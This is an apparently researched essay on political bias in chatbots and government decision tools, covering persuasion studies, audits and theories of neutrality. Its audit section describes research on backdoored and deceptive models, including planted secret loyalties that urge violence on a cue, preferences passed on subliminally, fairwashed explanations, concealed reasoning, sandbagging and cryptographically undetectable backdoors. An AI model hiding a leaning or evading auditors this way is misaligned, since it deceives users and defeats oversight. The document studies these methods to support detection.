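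Views of candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants' support for the candidates moved by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that shift remained after a month. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

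In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the models were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't easily persuade by giving more information, because a user who asked for a recipe would notice a lot of facts about taxation.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared the two approaches directly. The researchers built their own chatbot service and let 3,160 people use it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. At the end, some of those who had used the ordinary version had one conversation in which the chatbot argued its case openly.

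The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert effect was smaller mainly because the subject could rarely come up in conversation during the eight weeks.

The feed on X shifted a combined measure of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, which falls between the other two effects. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different opinions, but the order makes sense. About half of the posts in X's algorithmic feed were political, whereas a chatbot usually discusses politics only when the user brings it up.

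Suppose opinions on a proposal follow a bell curve, with half the public on each side. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations would then move about 1.4 percent of people from one side to the other, 0.12 about 5 percent, and 0.36 about 14 percent. Even the smallest shift could decide a close referendum if it affected everyone in the same direction and lasted until the vote.

### From experiments to ordinary use

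Most of these experiments were short. Fisher and colleagues' participants sent about five messages per conversation and gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so some of the shift may have faded within days. Small effects could also add up over years of use, but the eight-week study showed little sign of them building up quickly.

Paying people to discuss politics with a chatbot also guarantees a conversation that might never have happened otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues report their participants could stop after two exchanges but continued for seven on average, which suggests many were interested. But those people had already signed up for a survey, and the researchers doubt that the public would choose such long political discussions.

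Outside a laboratory, people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. Participants in the two field experiments kept all their usual sources of information, so those experiments are a better guide to everyday influence than the 9 points from a single conversation.

The tools in the experiments were probably more slanted than most of those in use. In the Princeton test before the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote, unlike a chatbot instructed to respond as a radical. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search pages, and their views on public issues moved towards whichever side the summary took. But *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries from real browsers usually toned down the original article's slant. Only 2.6 percent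 of neutral articles got a summary with an ideological slant. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what an owner could achieve by tilting such a tool than of what the tools do now.

Nearly all of this research measures opinions rather than decisions. David Rand, a senior author of both persuasion studies, told AFP that about one in 25 of the American participants changed their voting intention, but added that intentions are not votes (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). The mayors in Fisher and colleagues' study did make a decision, but with imaginary money. The best evidence that a changed tool alters real decisions comes from ICE, whose officers had less freedom to ignore their tool than chatbot users have.

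## Can a political leaning be hidden, and can an audit find it?

Evans and Koulish could read the point values in ICE's detention tool only because a records request and a lawsuit forced the government to release them. An owner who tilts a tool and expects people to check it has a reason to hide the change. Researchers have studied this kind of concealment, mostly by planting hidden behaviour in small models and having auditors look for it. An audit is a systematic examination of how a system behaves or how its developer built it.

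### How a leaning can escape notice

A leaning is hard to notice if it appears only on rare topics or after a particular cue. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favour a politician they do not name. When a user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the trained models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did this in about 70 percent of such conversations, but in at most 2.5 percent of conversations without this cue and at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician. In everyday conversations, their answers hardly differed from the original models'. Few owners would want such a drastic effect, and a milder one would probably be harder to recognise even when it appeared.

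A preference can also pass from one model to another through data that show no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, although it never saw the instruction about them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes other methods that transfer a preference through training data in which human readers and AI judges see at most a slight trace of it.

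The effect seems fragile, at least in open models. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent before training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method worked in only one of four models, and presents a more robust version. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply. Most of these experiments used favourite animals, so they give little idea of whether a whole political outlook would pass from model to model in this way.

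An owner can also keep an unfair model and offer an explanation that makes it look fairer. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of people it predicted to be high earners differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The researchers' software then searched for short lists of if–then rules that would reproduce most of the model's predictions while treating men and women more equally. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8 percent of people and had a gap of only 5.8 points. A standard auditing program ranked sex as the second most important factor in the real model and the least important in the explanation.

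Explanations for individuals were even easier to fake. For each woman in the test whom the model rejected, the software found a list of rules that gave her the same result and showed no gap between men and women similar to her. Someone who received only that explanation would have no reason to suspect the model.

An auditor could compare the explanation with the model's decisions on new cases, but any simplified account of a complicated model will be wrong about some of them, so a mismatch doesn't prove deceit. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that explanations that made a model look fairer than it was still held up for people outside the original group, and even for other models. Both papers deal with fairness between social groups, but an agency could use the same approach to explain away a rule that disadvantaged one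 party's voters, so the safest response is to test the system itself rather than its explanation.

Reading a chatbot's written reasoning has a similar weakness. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model that was told to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican. With simple instructions, it mentioned this identity in its reasoning 18 to 89 percent of the time. When researchers told it to conceal the identity, it never mentioned it, but the identity affected its answers at least as much. A model may also answer differently when it suspects a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected a test without saying so.

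### How many questions an auditor needs

Suppose that a leaning shows on a share *p* of the prompts an auditor might send. A random prompt misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random prompts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the leaning shows on one prompt in a thousand (*p* = 0.001), an auditor who sends 3,000 prompts has about a 5 percent chance of never seeing it. The table gives the chance for other cases.

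| Share of prompts that show the leaning | 300 prompts | 3,000 prompts | 30,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% |

To reduce the risk of missing a leaning to 5 percent, an auditor needs about 3/*p* prompts, where *p* is the share of prompts that reveal it. A leaning that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many prompts to find.

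These figures assume that the auditor recognises the leaning whenever it appears. As Phan and colleagues point out, a single slanted answer can be hard to spot, because each extra caveat or sceptical remark is defensible by itself. If the auditor recognises only half of the slanted answers, the chance of finding none in 3,000 prompts rises from 5 to 22 percent.

Targeted prompts work much better. Suppose the leaning affects one of 200 political topics and appears in half of the answers about it. An auditor with 3,000 prompts can ask 15 questions on every topic. The chance that all 15 questions on the affected topic miss the leaning is 0.5¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. The auditor can improve on this by sending matched requests from the left and the right, because a difference between two answers is easier to see than a slant in one.

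Points-based tools can be even easier to audit. An auditor would have found the 14 points that ICE's tool added for recent arrivals by running it on two invented files that differed only in the date of entry, one just before 1 January 2014 and one just after. But the auditor would have needed permission to run the tool and the idea of changing the date.

A targeted audit fails when the affected topic isn't on the auditor's list, and a hidden cue makes that list much longer because each topic has to be tested with each possible cue. With 200 topics and 50 kinds of user, there are 10,000 combinations, and asking 15 questions about each would take 150,000 prompts. Lamerton and Roger conclude that trying every plausible politician with every plausible cue would take too many resources, so auditors have to start with the most likely combinations.

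### Searches for planted behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams who did not know the objective then looked for it, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

People can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI auditors that could repeat it many times. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an auditor that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its activations found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. It often fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many auditors and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Searching the training data and examining the activations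 were both key to success. Anthropic had also used this exercise to develop the auditor, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test, AuditBench, from 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model and trained the models not to confess. At least two of the behaviours are political: a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation when a user brings up a specific law. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

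The table compares these results with Lamerton and Roger's. The exercises used different planted behaviours, so success rates are comparable only within an exercise. In addition, Lamerton and Roger's figures are shares of individual answers, not of whole investigations.

| Exercise | What the auditor could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one AI auditor | Chat, activations and training data | 13% |
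| Anthropic, pooled AI auditors | Chat, activations and training data | 42% |
| AuditBench | Chat only | 35.5% |
| AuditBench | Chat and many plain-text completions | 58.0% |
| AuditBench | Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Outputs, politician unknown | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Outputs, politician known | 0–17% |

The best tool in AuditBench needed only the model's outputs. It generated up to 100 varied openings and had the model continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format, where the model was more likely to reveal its hidden behavior. Most companies do not let the public use their chatbots this way, so an outside auditor would need the company's cooperation even for some tests that rely only on outputs.

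Tools that read or changed a model's activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on those trained most strongly not to confess. Steering a model towards honesty made it report faults it did not have, and the auditor wasted time on them.

The results for scepticism about AI regulation suggest that such tools help an auditor find the right topic to ask about. On one version of the model, the auditor found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, mainly because it did not know to ask about AI policy. With a tool that picked out recognisable features in the activations, it succeeded in 8 attempts, because features related to government and regulation led it to that topic. The number rose to 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations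 in ordinary language, and to 15 with one that forced the model to begin its answers with chosen words.

Other studies are more favourable to examining activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a tool that answers questions about activations matched or beat the best output-only methods on two of three tests with secret-keeping models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. AI auditors that used these descriptions explained the behaviour of Anthropic's 2025 model better than auditors with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, though, so an auditor has to check them in other ways.

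AuditBench is a poor test for false alarms, because every model in it has something to find and at least nine of an auditor's ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. A real auditor also has to recognize when a model has nothing to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of this. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, but did not train them to hide it. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three and did not flag two harmless models.

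Auditors did worse in another exercise, where some models deliberately performed below their ability and the auditors could not identify them from outputs alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to support quantitative guarantees. The same caution applies to the figures in the table. A leaning that develops gradually throughout training may also be harder to trace than one researchers add at the end.

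### What outputs, weights, data and records can show

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What an auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How the system treats the topics and users that the auditor tries | Rare topics, unknown cues, and the reason for a leaning |
| Weights | Clues to topics and objectives that do not appear in the answers | Who put them there, and whether they affect users |
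| Training data | Slanted examples and where they came from | Preferences passed on through innocent-looking data, and later changes to prompts |
| Change records | Who changed a setting, when, and for what stated reason | Accidental leanings, and changes that nobody wrote down |

Auditors can easily read too much into a model's internals. For example, Tam found a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. A model trained on a lot of political text would probably have such a direction even if its answers were balanced, because it has to recognise partisan writing to discuss it.

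Lamerton and Roger got their most promising results from inspecting the training data. They had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from the data and rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5 percent of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted. When 3.125 percent was planted, one of the three with the top rating was. A random sample of 100 would have contained about 12 planted conversations in the first case and three in the second, so the monitor probably gave most of them a lower rating, but a single clear example is enough to start an investigation.

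The planted conversations encouraged political violence, which is much easier to spot than a mild preference for one party's tax plan. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that the kind of data used in subliminal learning might pass such a check completely.

Of the four, only change records can show intent directly. Tests of ICE's tool could have revealed the points for a date of entry, but not why ICE had added them. An auditor can also use the records to look up what changed in a certain week and test that change.

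### Backdoors that no test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in some cases, a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor so well that no practical test will find it. A backdoor is a mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret signal. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company could sell customers advice on how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves the loan.

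Their more general result applies to auditors who can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the model. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a computer can easily check. A developer can add such a check to any classifier, so that a valid signature hidden in the input changes the result. Without the key, no one can feasibly compute even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Further training may not remove the backdoor.

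A stronger but narrower result shows that a developer can hide tampering even from auditors who also have the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of classifier, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The developer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Like much of modern cryptography, both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

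The theorem's result about weights does not extend to the training of large language models. More importantly for politics, an undetectable backdoor has practically no effect until someone uses the key to prepare an input. A chatbot that slants its answers to millions of users does so on ordinary questions, so an auditor can find the slant by asking those questions. An undetectable backdoor would therefore be more useful to an official who wanted to get an ally's grant approved than to an owner who wanted to sway voters. The proof also considers only what people can learn by examining the classifier, so an email or a former employee might still reveal the backdoor.

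Outsiders who want to tamper with a model often have to slip altered examples into its training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a secret signal enters a model only through the labels on such examples, the model has to learn to recognise the signal from them, and a defender could learn it in the same way. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples of the signal as the attacker used. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, backdoors that worked could be reconstructed, and the attacker could not plant signals too complex for the defender to reconstruct. This is reassuring about outsiders who poison data, provided the defender can find examples of the signal, but it does not cover a developer who controls the weights or the random numbers.

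Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to prevent backdoors without detecting them. The customer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the developer followed the agreed procedure, but producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. This approach also works only if the customer can specify the procedure, and most customers hire a developer because they can't. The customer could instead add random noise to every input, which can mask a small signal, but a developer who knows how much noise to expect can choose a signal that survives it.

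### Remedies for hidden changes

Publishing the system prompt, as xAI began to do in 2025, takes almost no effort. But it leaves the other settings hidden, and readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

Auditors can partly check whether a prompt has changed by comparing outputs. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a test other researchers had designed to check whether a service uses a particular prompt. The auditor asks the same questions many times on two occasions, and software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software averages the lists for each occasion and measures how much the two averages differ. It then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large. If chance does so less than 5 percent of the time, the test reports a change.

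Kröger and Barkett tried this test on prompts that gave a model a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the belief. The questions were about politics in general and did not refer to the theory. The test distinguished changed from unchanged prompts 98 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. It was also right in all 50 trials with Grok 4's published prompt and a version the researchers had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian outlook.

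This is impressive for a method that needs no access to the model's internals, but it detects any change, political or not. Even a spelling mistake in the prompt can set it off. An auditor therefore needs a second step, such as sending matched left-wing and right-wing requests, to find out whether a change favours one side. An auditor who ran the method every day at the 5 percent level would also expect about 18 false alarms a year if nothing had changed. The method can't detect a leaning that was there from the beginning, because it has no earlier version to compare with.

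Paired comparisons would be much more useful if companies kept old versions available and published a log of changes. An auditor could then test the model from just before and just after a change, as The New York Times did with Grok's prompts. The log should cover filters, search sources and retraining as well as prompts. Because the company writes the log, it may leave out the change that matters most. Paired comparisons could help reveal such an omission, since a clear shift in the answers on a date with no entry would need explaining.

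An audit does not help if a company shows the auditor one model and gives the public another. A cryptographic proof could rule that out. The company would publish a fingerprint of the audited model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and use it to prove that the same model produced the answers users received. The proof would also have to cover the system prompt, the filters and the search sources, or the company could introduce a political leaning through those instead. For large models, the amount of computation required is a serious obstacle to routine use. Even a perfect proof would show only that the public had the audited model, so it would not reveal a leaning that the audit had missed.

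Legal access to records can reveal drafts, emails and the reasons people gave for a change, which technical tests cannot. Getting them is slow, and the first answer may be wrong or incomplete, as it was for ICE's scoring rules and the cancelled humanities grants. Both cases involved public agencies. Freedom-of-information law does not apply to private chatbot companies, so outsiders usually need a lawsuit, a regulator's order or a customer whose contract requires disclosure.

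## Can a decision tool be politically neutral?

When an audit shows that a tool favors one political side, its owner can reply that every tool favors some side, so the finding proves nothing. Several arguments from philosophers and computer scientists seem to support this reply, but most of them rule out only some kinds of neutrality.

### The price of an error

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't do their work without making moral judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

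In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson extends the argument to machine learning. A program that recognises human shapes correctly only 70 percent of the time could be acceptable for switching on office lights, but not in a self-driving car.

For a risk score, the judgement fits in one line of algebra. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that a person will miss a court hearing with probability *p*. Detaining someone who would have attended does an amount of harm *D*, and releasing someone who then misses the hearing does harm *M*. The expected harm is (1 − p)D from detention and pM from release, so detention does less harm when

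p > D / (D + M)

If wrongful detention and a missed hearing are equally bad, the threshold for detention is a 0.5 probability of missing the hearing. Someone who thinks wrongful detention is four times as bad would set it at 0.8, and someone who thinks a missed hearing is four times as bad would set it at 0.2. A person with a 40 percent chance of missing the hearing would be released under the first two thresholds and detained under the third. Better data would improve the estimate of that chance, but people would still have to judge how much a week of someone's freedom is worth.

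The usual objection is that scientists should report the probability and let somebody else decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is that number. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey disagreed, arguing that stating a degree of confidence is different from accepting anything. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the criticism of Rudner but argues that people who advise governments still have to make value judgements for practical reasons.

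Some tools stop at a probability, or their makers say they do. The company behind COMPAS, a program that rates how likely American defendants are to reoffend, describes its scores as an aid to assessment, which comes before any decision. Johnson accepts that this might keep a small part of the process free of values, but points out that most algorithms go on to classify. Both a filter that blocks a post and a grid that recommends detention have applied a threshold.

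Values can also enter before a model produces any probability. *Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) describes studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which researchers had to judge whether borderline changes in rats' livers were tumours. A mistake in either direction could have led to the wrong regulations. People who label posts to train a hate-speech classifier face the same problem with borderline posts. If they label most of these posts as hateful, the classifier's probabilities will be higher, whatever threshold the platform later chooses.

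Sterkenburg (2025) warns in *Values in Machine Learning* that some arguments of this kind are too hasty, because designers often have good technical reasons to prefer one method over another. But he agrees that designers inevitably make other value judgements when they put those reasons into practice.

A tool's recommendations do not follow from the data alone, because they also depend on how serious each kind of error is judged to be. That does not make every tool partisan. Conservatives and liberals both want more certainty that a drug is not poisonous than that a belt buckle is not defective. The judgment becomes political when the parties disagree about it, as they do about detention, and even then a tool can give an error the same weight for everyone.

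### Measures of fairness that conflict

People who agree on how serious an error is may still disagree about who should bear the errors. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of COMPAS. It found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of another arrest for both groups.

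Both sides were right about the numbers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed why a tool can't usually satisfy both. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: among people with a score of 0.7, 70 percent of each group go on to do what the tool predicts, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: the people who will do it have the same average score in both groups.
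- Balance for the negative class: the people who won't do it have the same average score in both groups.

The proof is short. Let *b* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who will do what the tool predicts. Let *y* be the average score of those members and *x* the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to *b*, so

(1 − b)x + by = b

which is the same as

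(1 − b)x = b(1 − y)

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the tool predicts everyone perfectly. A tool can therefore meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as much as to software.

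*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports a similar result for tools that predict reoffending. An invented example with two ratings, high and low, shows the conflict.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court | 500 | 200 |
| Would attend | 500 | 800 |
| Rated high and would miss court | 400 | 160 |
| Rated high but would attend | 100 | 40 |
| **Share of high ratings that are correct** | **80%** | **80%** |
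| **Share of those who would miss court rated high** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Share of those who would attend rated high** | **20%** | **5%** |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups by two of these measures, but someone who would have attended is four times as likely to get a high rating in Group A as in Group B. Unless the tool becomes perfect, equalising the last row would make at least one of the other two unequal. In the earlier example of posts by two parties' supporters, the error rates matched but the share of removals that were mistaken differed.

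These theorems show that no tool can be neutral in effect by every reasonable measure at once. They don't justify avoidable errors, such as a classifier mistaking one party's corrections for false claims.

The theorems also assume that somebody knows who really belongs in the positive class. The COMPAS analysis used new arrests, which are an imperfect record of new crimes. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. When a chatbot writes about abortion, no later event will show which answer was correct, so there is no error rate to equalise.

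### Politics in the design itself

Changing a machine's settings may not be enough if the problem is the kind of machine it is. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argued that people should judge technologies by the forms of power they embody as well as by their efficiency. His best-known example is the low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, New York. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and therefore many poor and Black people. Historians have since questioned the story, partly because the parkways' rules banned buses anyway.

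Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester describes a machine that favoured large growers, whether or not its developers intended it to. Researchers at the University of California developed the harvester, which cost more than $50,000 and made sense only on large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

Winner also thought that some technologies require a particular political arrangement no matter who owns them. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command.

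ICE could set its detention tool to recommend more releases or fewer, but it could less easily change who the tool gave power to. Software that scores every case from a central table gives influence to whoever edits the table, even if the scores are lenient. Officers could still override the tool, so the shift in power was incomplete. Winner's argument is a good answer to anyone who calls such software "only a tool", but it doesn't show that every design helps a political party, since the harvester helped large growers regardless of how they voted.

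### What should neutrality require?

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about the state, which many liberals think should be neutral between different views of how to live. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality: A Reinterpretation and Defense*, distinguishes several versions of this demand. Under neutrality of aim, the state may not try to make one way of life more successful than another. John Rawls described neutrality in similar terms. Under neutrality of justification, the state may not base a policy on the judgement that one way of life is better. Under neutrality of effect, no way of life may do better or worse because of the policy.

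Almost no policy is neutral in effect. Patten points out that even basic liberties make it harder for boring or unpopular ways of life to survive, because people can leave them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, though the philosopher Steven Wall thinks they do so too quickly.

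The versions of neutrality based on aims and justifications have the opposite fault, because they count too many policies as neutral. Patten imagines a government that gives the majority's church official status because this will make citizens respect the state. The legislators have no opinion on whether the religion is true and no wish to spread it. They meet both standards, yet most people would say they had favoured one religion. Similarly, a platform could demote one party's posts only because advertisers dislike them, and claim that it had no political aim.

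Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, under which a policy is neutral if it gives each side the same help or hindrance. A town that opens its field to any team sport treats softball and cricket alike, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. A state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 percent and those used in another at 25 percent treats the two ways of life unequally, even if the tax changes nobody's behaviour.

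Neutrality of treatment is a stricter standard than neutrality of procedure. A chatbot that blocks all criticism of one named party is neutral in procedure because it applies the same rule to every user, but it protects that party and not its rivals. Paired tests like Anthropic's come close to measuring neutrality of treatment.

Conduct can be neutral even when the reason for it is not. Patten gives the example of the United States, which might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship. A developer can likewise want an even-handed chatbot for commercial or liberal reasons. This is a convincing answer to Fisher and colleagues, who object that neutrality is a paradox because anyone who asks for it is already promoting values such as tolerance and civility. For Patten, the reason for neutrality also explains its limits. The state should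 be neutral so that people have a fair chance to live by their own values, so it owes no neutrality to views that would deny others that chance.

A harder problem is that a policy of neutrality can depend on an answer to the moral question it claims to avoid, as Michael Sandel (1994) argues in his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. In 1858 Senator Stephen Douglas wanted the national government to take no position on slavery and let each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln replied that this policy made sense only to someone who did not think slavery was a great wrong. Sandel makes the same point about abortion. Leaving the decision to each woman is reasonable if a fetus is not a person, so the policy depends on an answer to that moral question.

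This objection is weaker against a chatbot than against a law, because a chatbot that summarises both sides of the abortion debate doesn't decide who may have an abortion. Still, someone who regards abortion as killing may find the balanced summary offensive, as most people would a balanced summary of the arguments for and against slavery. Neutrality of stance therefore requires deciding which questions count as open, and people will disagree about that for political reasons.

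### How to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues have other reasons for calling political neutrality impossible. They argue that moderate views are themselves a political position, which is a version of the problem of where to put the midpoint. They also argue that doing nothing helps the stronger side. That is a good objection to neutrality of effect, but a chatbot that endorses no candidate treats the front-runner and the underdog alike, even though the front-runner remains ahead.

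Finally, they argue that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because effects are uncertain and motives are hidden. But partial verification is possible. The lawsuits over the humanities grants and ICE's tool uncovered enough documents and testimony to show what officials were trying to do.

Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways developers can still approximate it.

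| Approach | What the system does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Frustrates users and can withhold facts they need, such as their rights |
| Avoidance | Gives related information without answering | Can confuse people, and stating the current budget may look like approving of it |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Produces long answers, and somebody has to decide what is reasonable |
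| Output transparency | Takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The slant can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Responds alike whoever asks, and to similar questions about each side | Can't adapt to the user, and the standard answer may itself be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | Adopts the user's own leaning | Reinforces what the user already thinks |
| System transparency | Comes with a description of its leanings and their likely sources | Leaves the leanings in place |
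| Neutrality through diversity | Competes with systems that lean other ways | Users have to know the leanings and sort out contradictory answers |

Giving several views is the most natural approach for a chatbot, but it can create a false balance. If someone asks whether human activity is warming the climate, an answer that gives equal space to "yes" and "no" misleads them about the evidence. Fisher and colleagues add that information quality may differ between political sides, so a developer who insists on equal space may have to include more misinformation.

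A sensible chatbot asked about a carbon tax would state the science plainly and then give several views on who should pay. Many questions are harder to divide this way, and the developer still has to decide when a factual question is settled. Rudner's argument applies to that decision too. If the developer waits too long, the chatbot will keep presenting a false claim as possibly true, but deciding too early may mean dismissing a minority that turns out to be right.

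A model can also be too balanced on questions of value. Fisher and colleagues tested four models on 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought a model should answer these questions directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6 percent of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views 68.8 percent of the time and avoided the question 16.7 percent of the time. On contested political questions, where the researchers wanted several views, GPT-4o gave them in 99.3 percent of its answers, while DeepSeek-R1 took a side in about 21 percent.

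These models are old, and the researchers chose which approach was right for each kind of question. GPT-4o sorted the answers, including its own, and a small human check found only 75 percent agreement. The results are still a useful warning that a developer who makes a chatbot balanced on taxes can end up with one that hedges about basic rights.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would break down a system's leanings, for example into economic and social ones, and describe possible sources, such as the training data and the people who rated the system's answers. Different countries would need different labels, and it is an open question who should write them. A label also may not protect the people who read it. In the earlier experiment with hidden instructions, noticing a chatbot's slant didn't seem to protect participants.

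Most of these approaches suit chatbots better than tools that officials use on other people, because a detainee can't choose a different risk score the way a reader can switch chatbots. Refusal also works differently in these tools. When ICE's grid returned "supervisor decides", it in effect gave no recommendation, and a person had to take responsibility for the decision, but similar cases could end differently in different offices.

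### Tunable and tuned

Every system with settings is tunable, meaning that somebody could change its outputs. The error-cost argument also implies that no choice of threshold is free of values. Neither point shows that anybody has tuned a particular system towards a political outcome. An owner who responds to a specific complaint by saying that all tools are biased has not addressed the complaint.

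*Values in Science* (Douglas, 2016) distinguishes between indirect and direct roles for values. Values play an indirect role when they affect how much evidence someone requires, and a direct role when they replace the evidence. An official who lowers a detention threshold because missed hearings are a serious problem is using values indirectly. An official who adds points for a date of entry because the government wants to deport recent arrivals is using them directly, even though the official still calls the result "flight risk". A dishonest official could present the second choice as the first, but would have to show that the date predicts missed hearings better than the factors already in the score.

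Motives alone are a poor guide to whether a decision is justified. Sterkenburg repeats an example of a politician who votes for better healthcare for old people because he owns nursing homes. His motive is selfish, but there may be a good case for the policy. There may also be a good case for a threshold that an official chose out of spite. People affected by the threshold can test its stated justification even when they can't know the official's motive.

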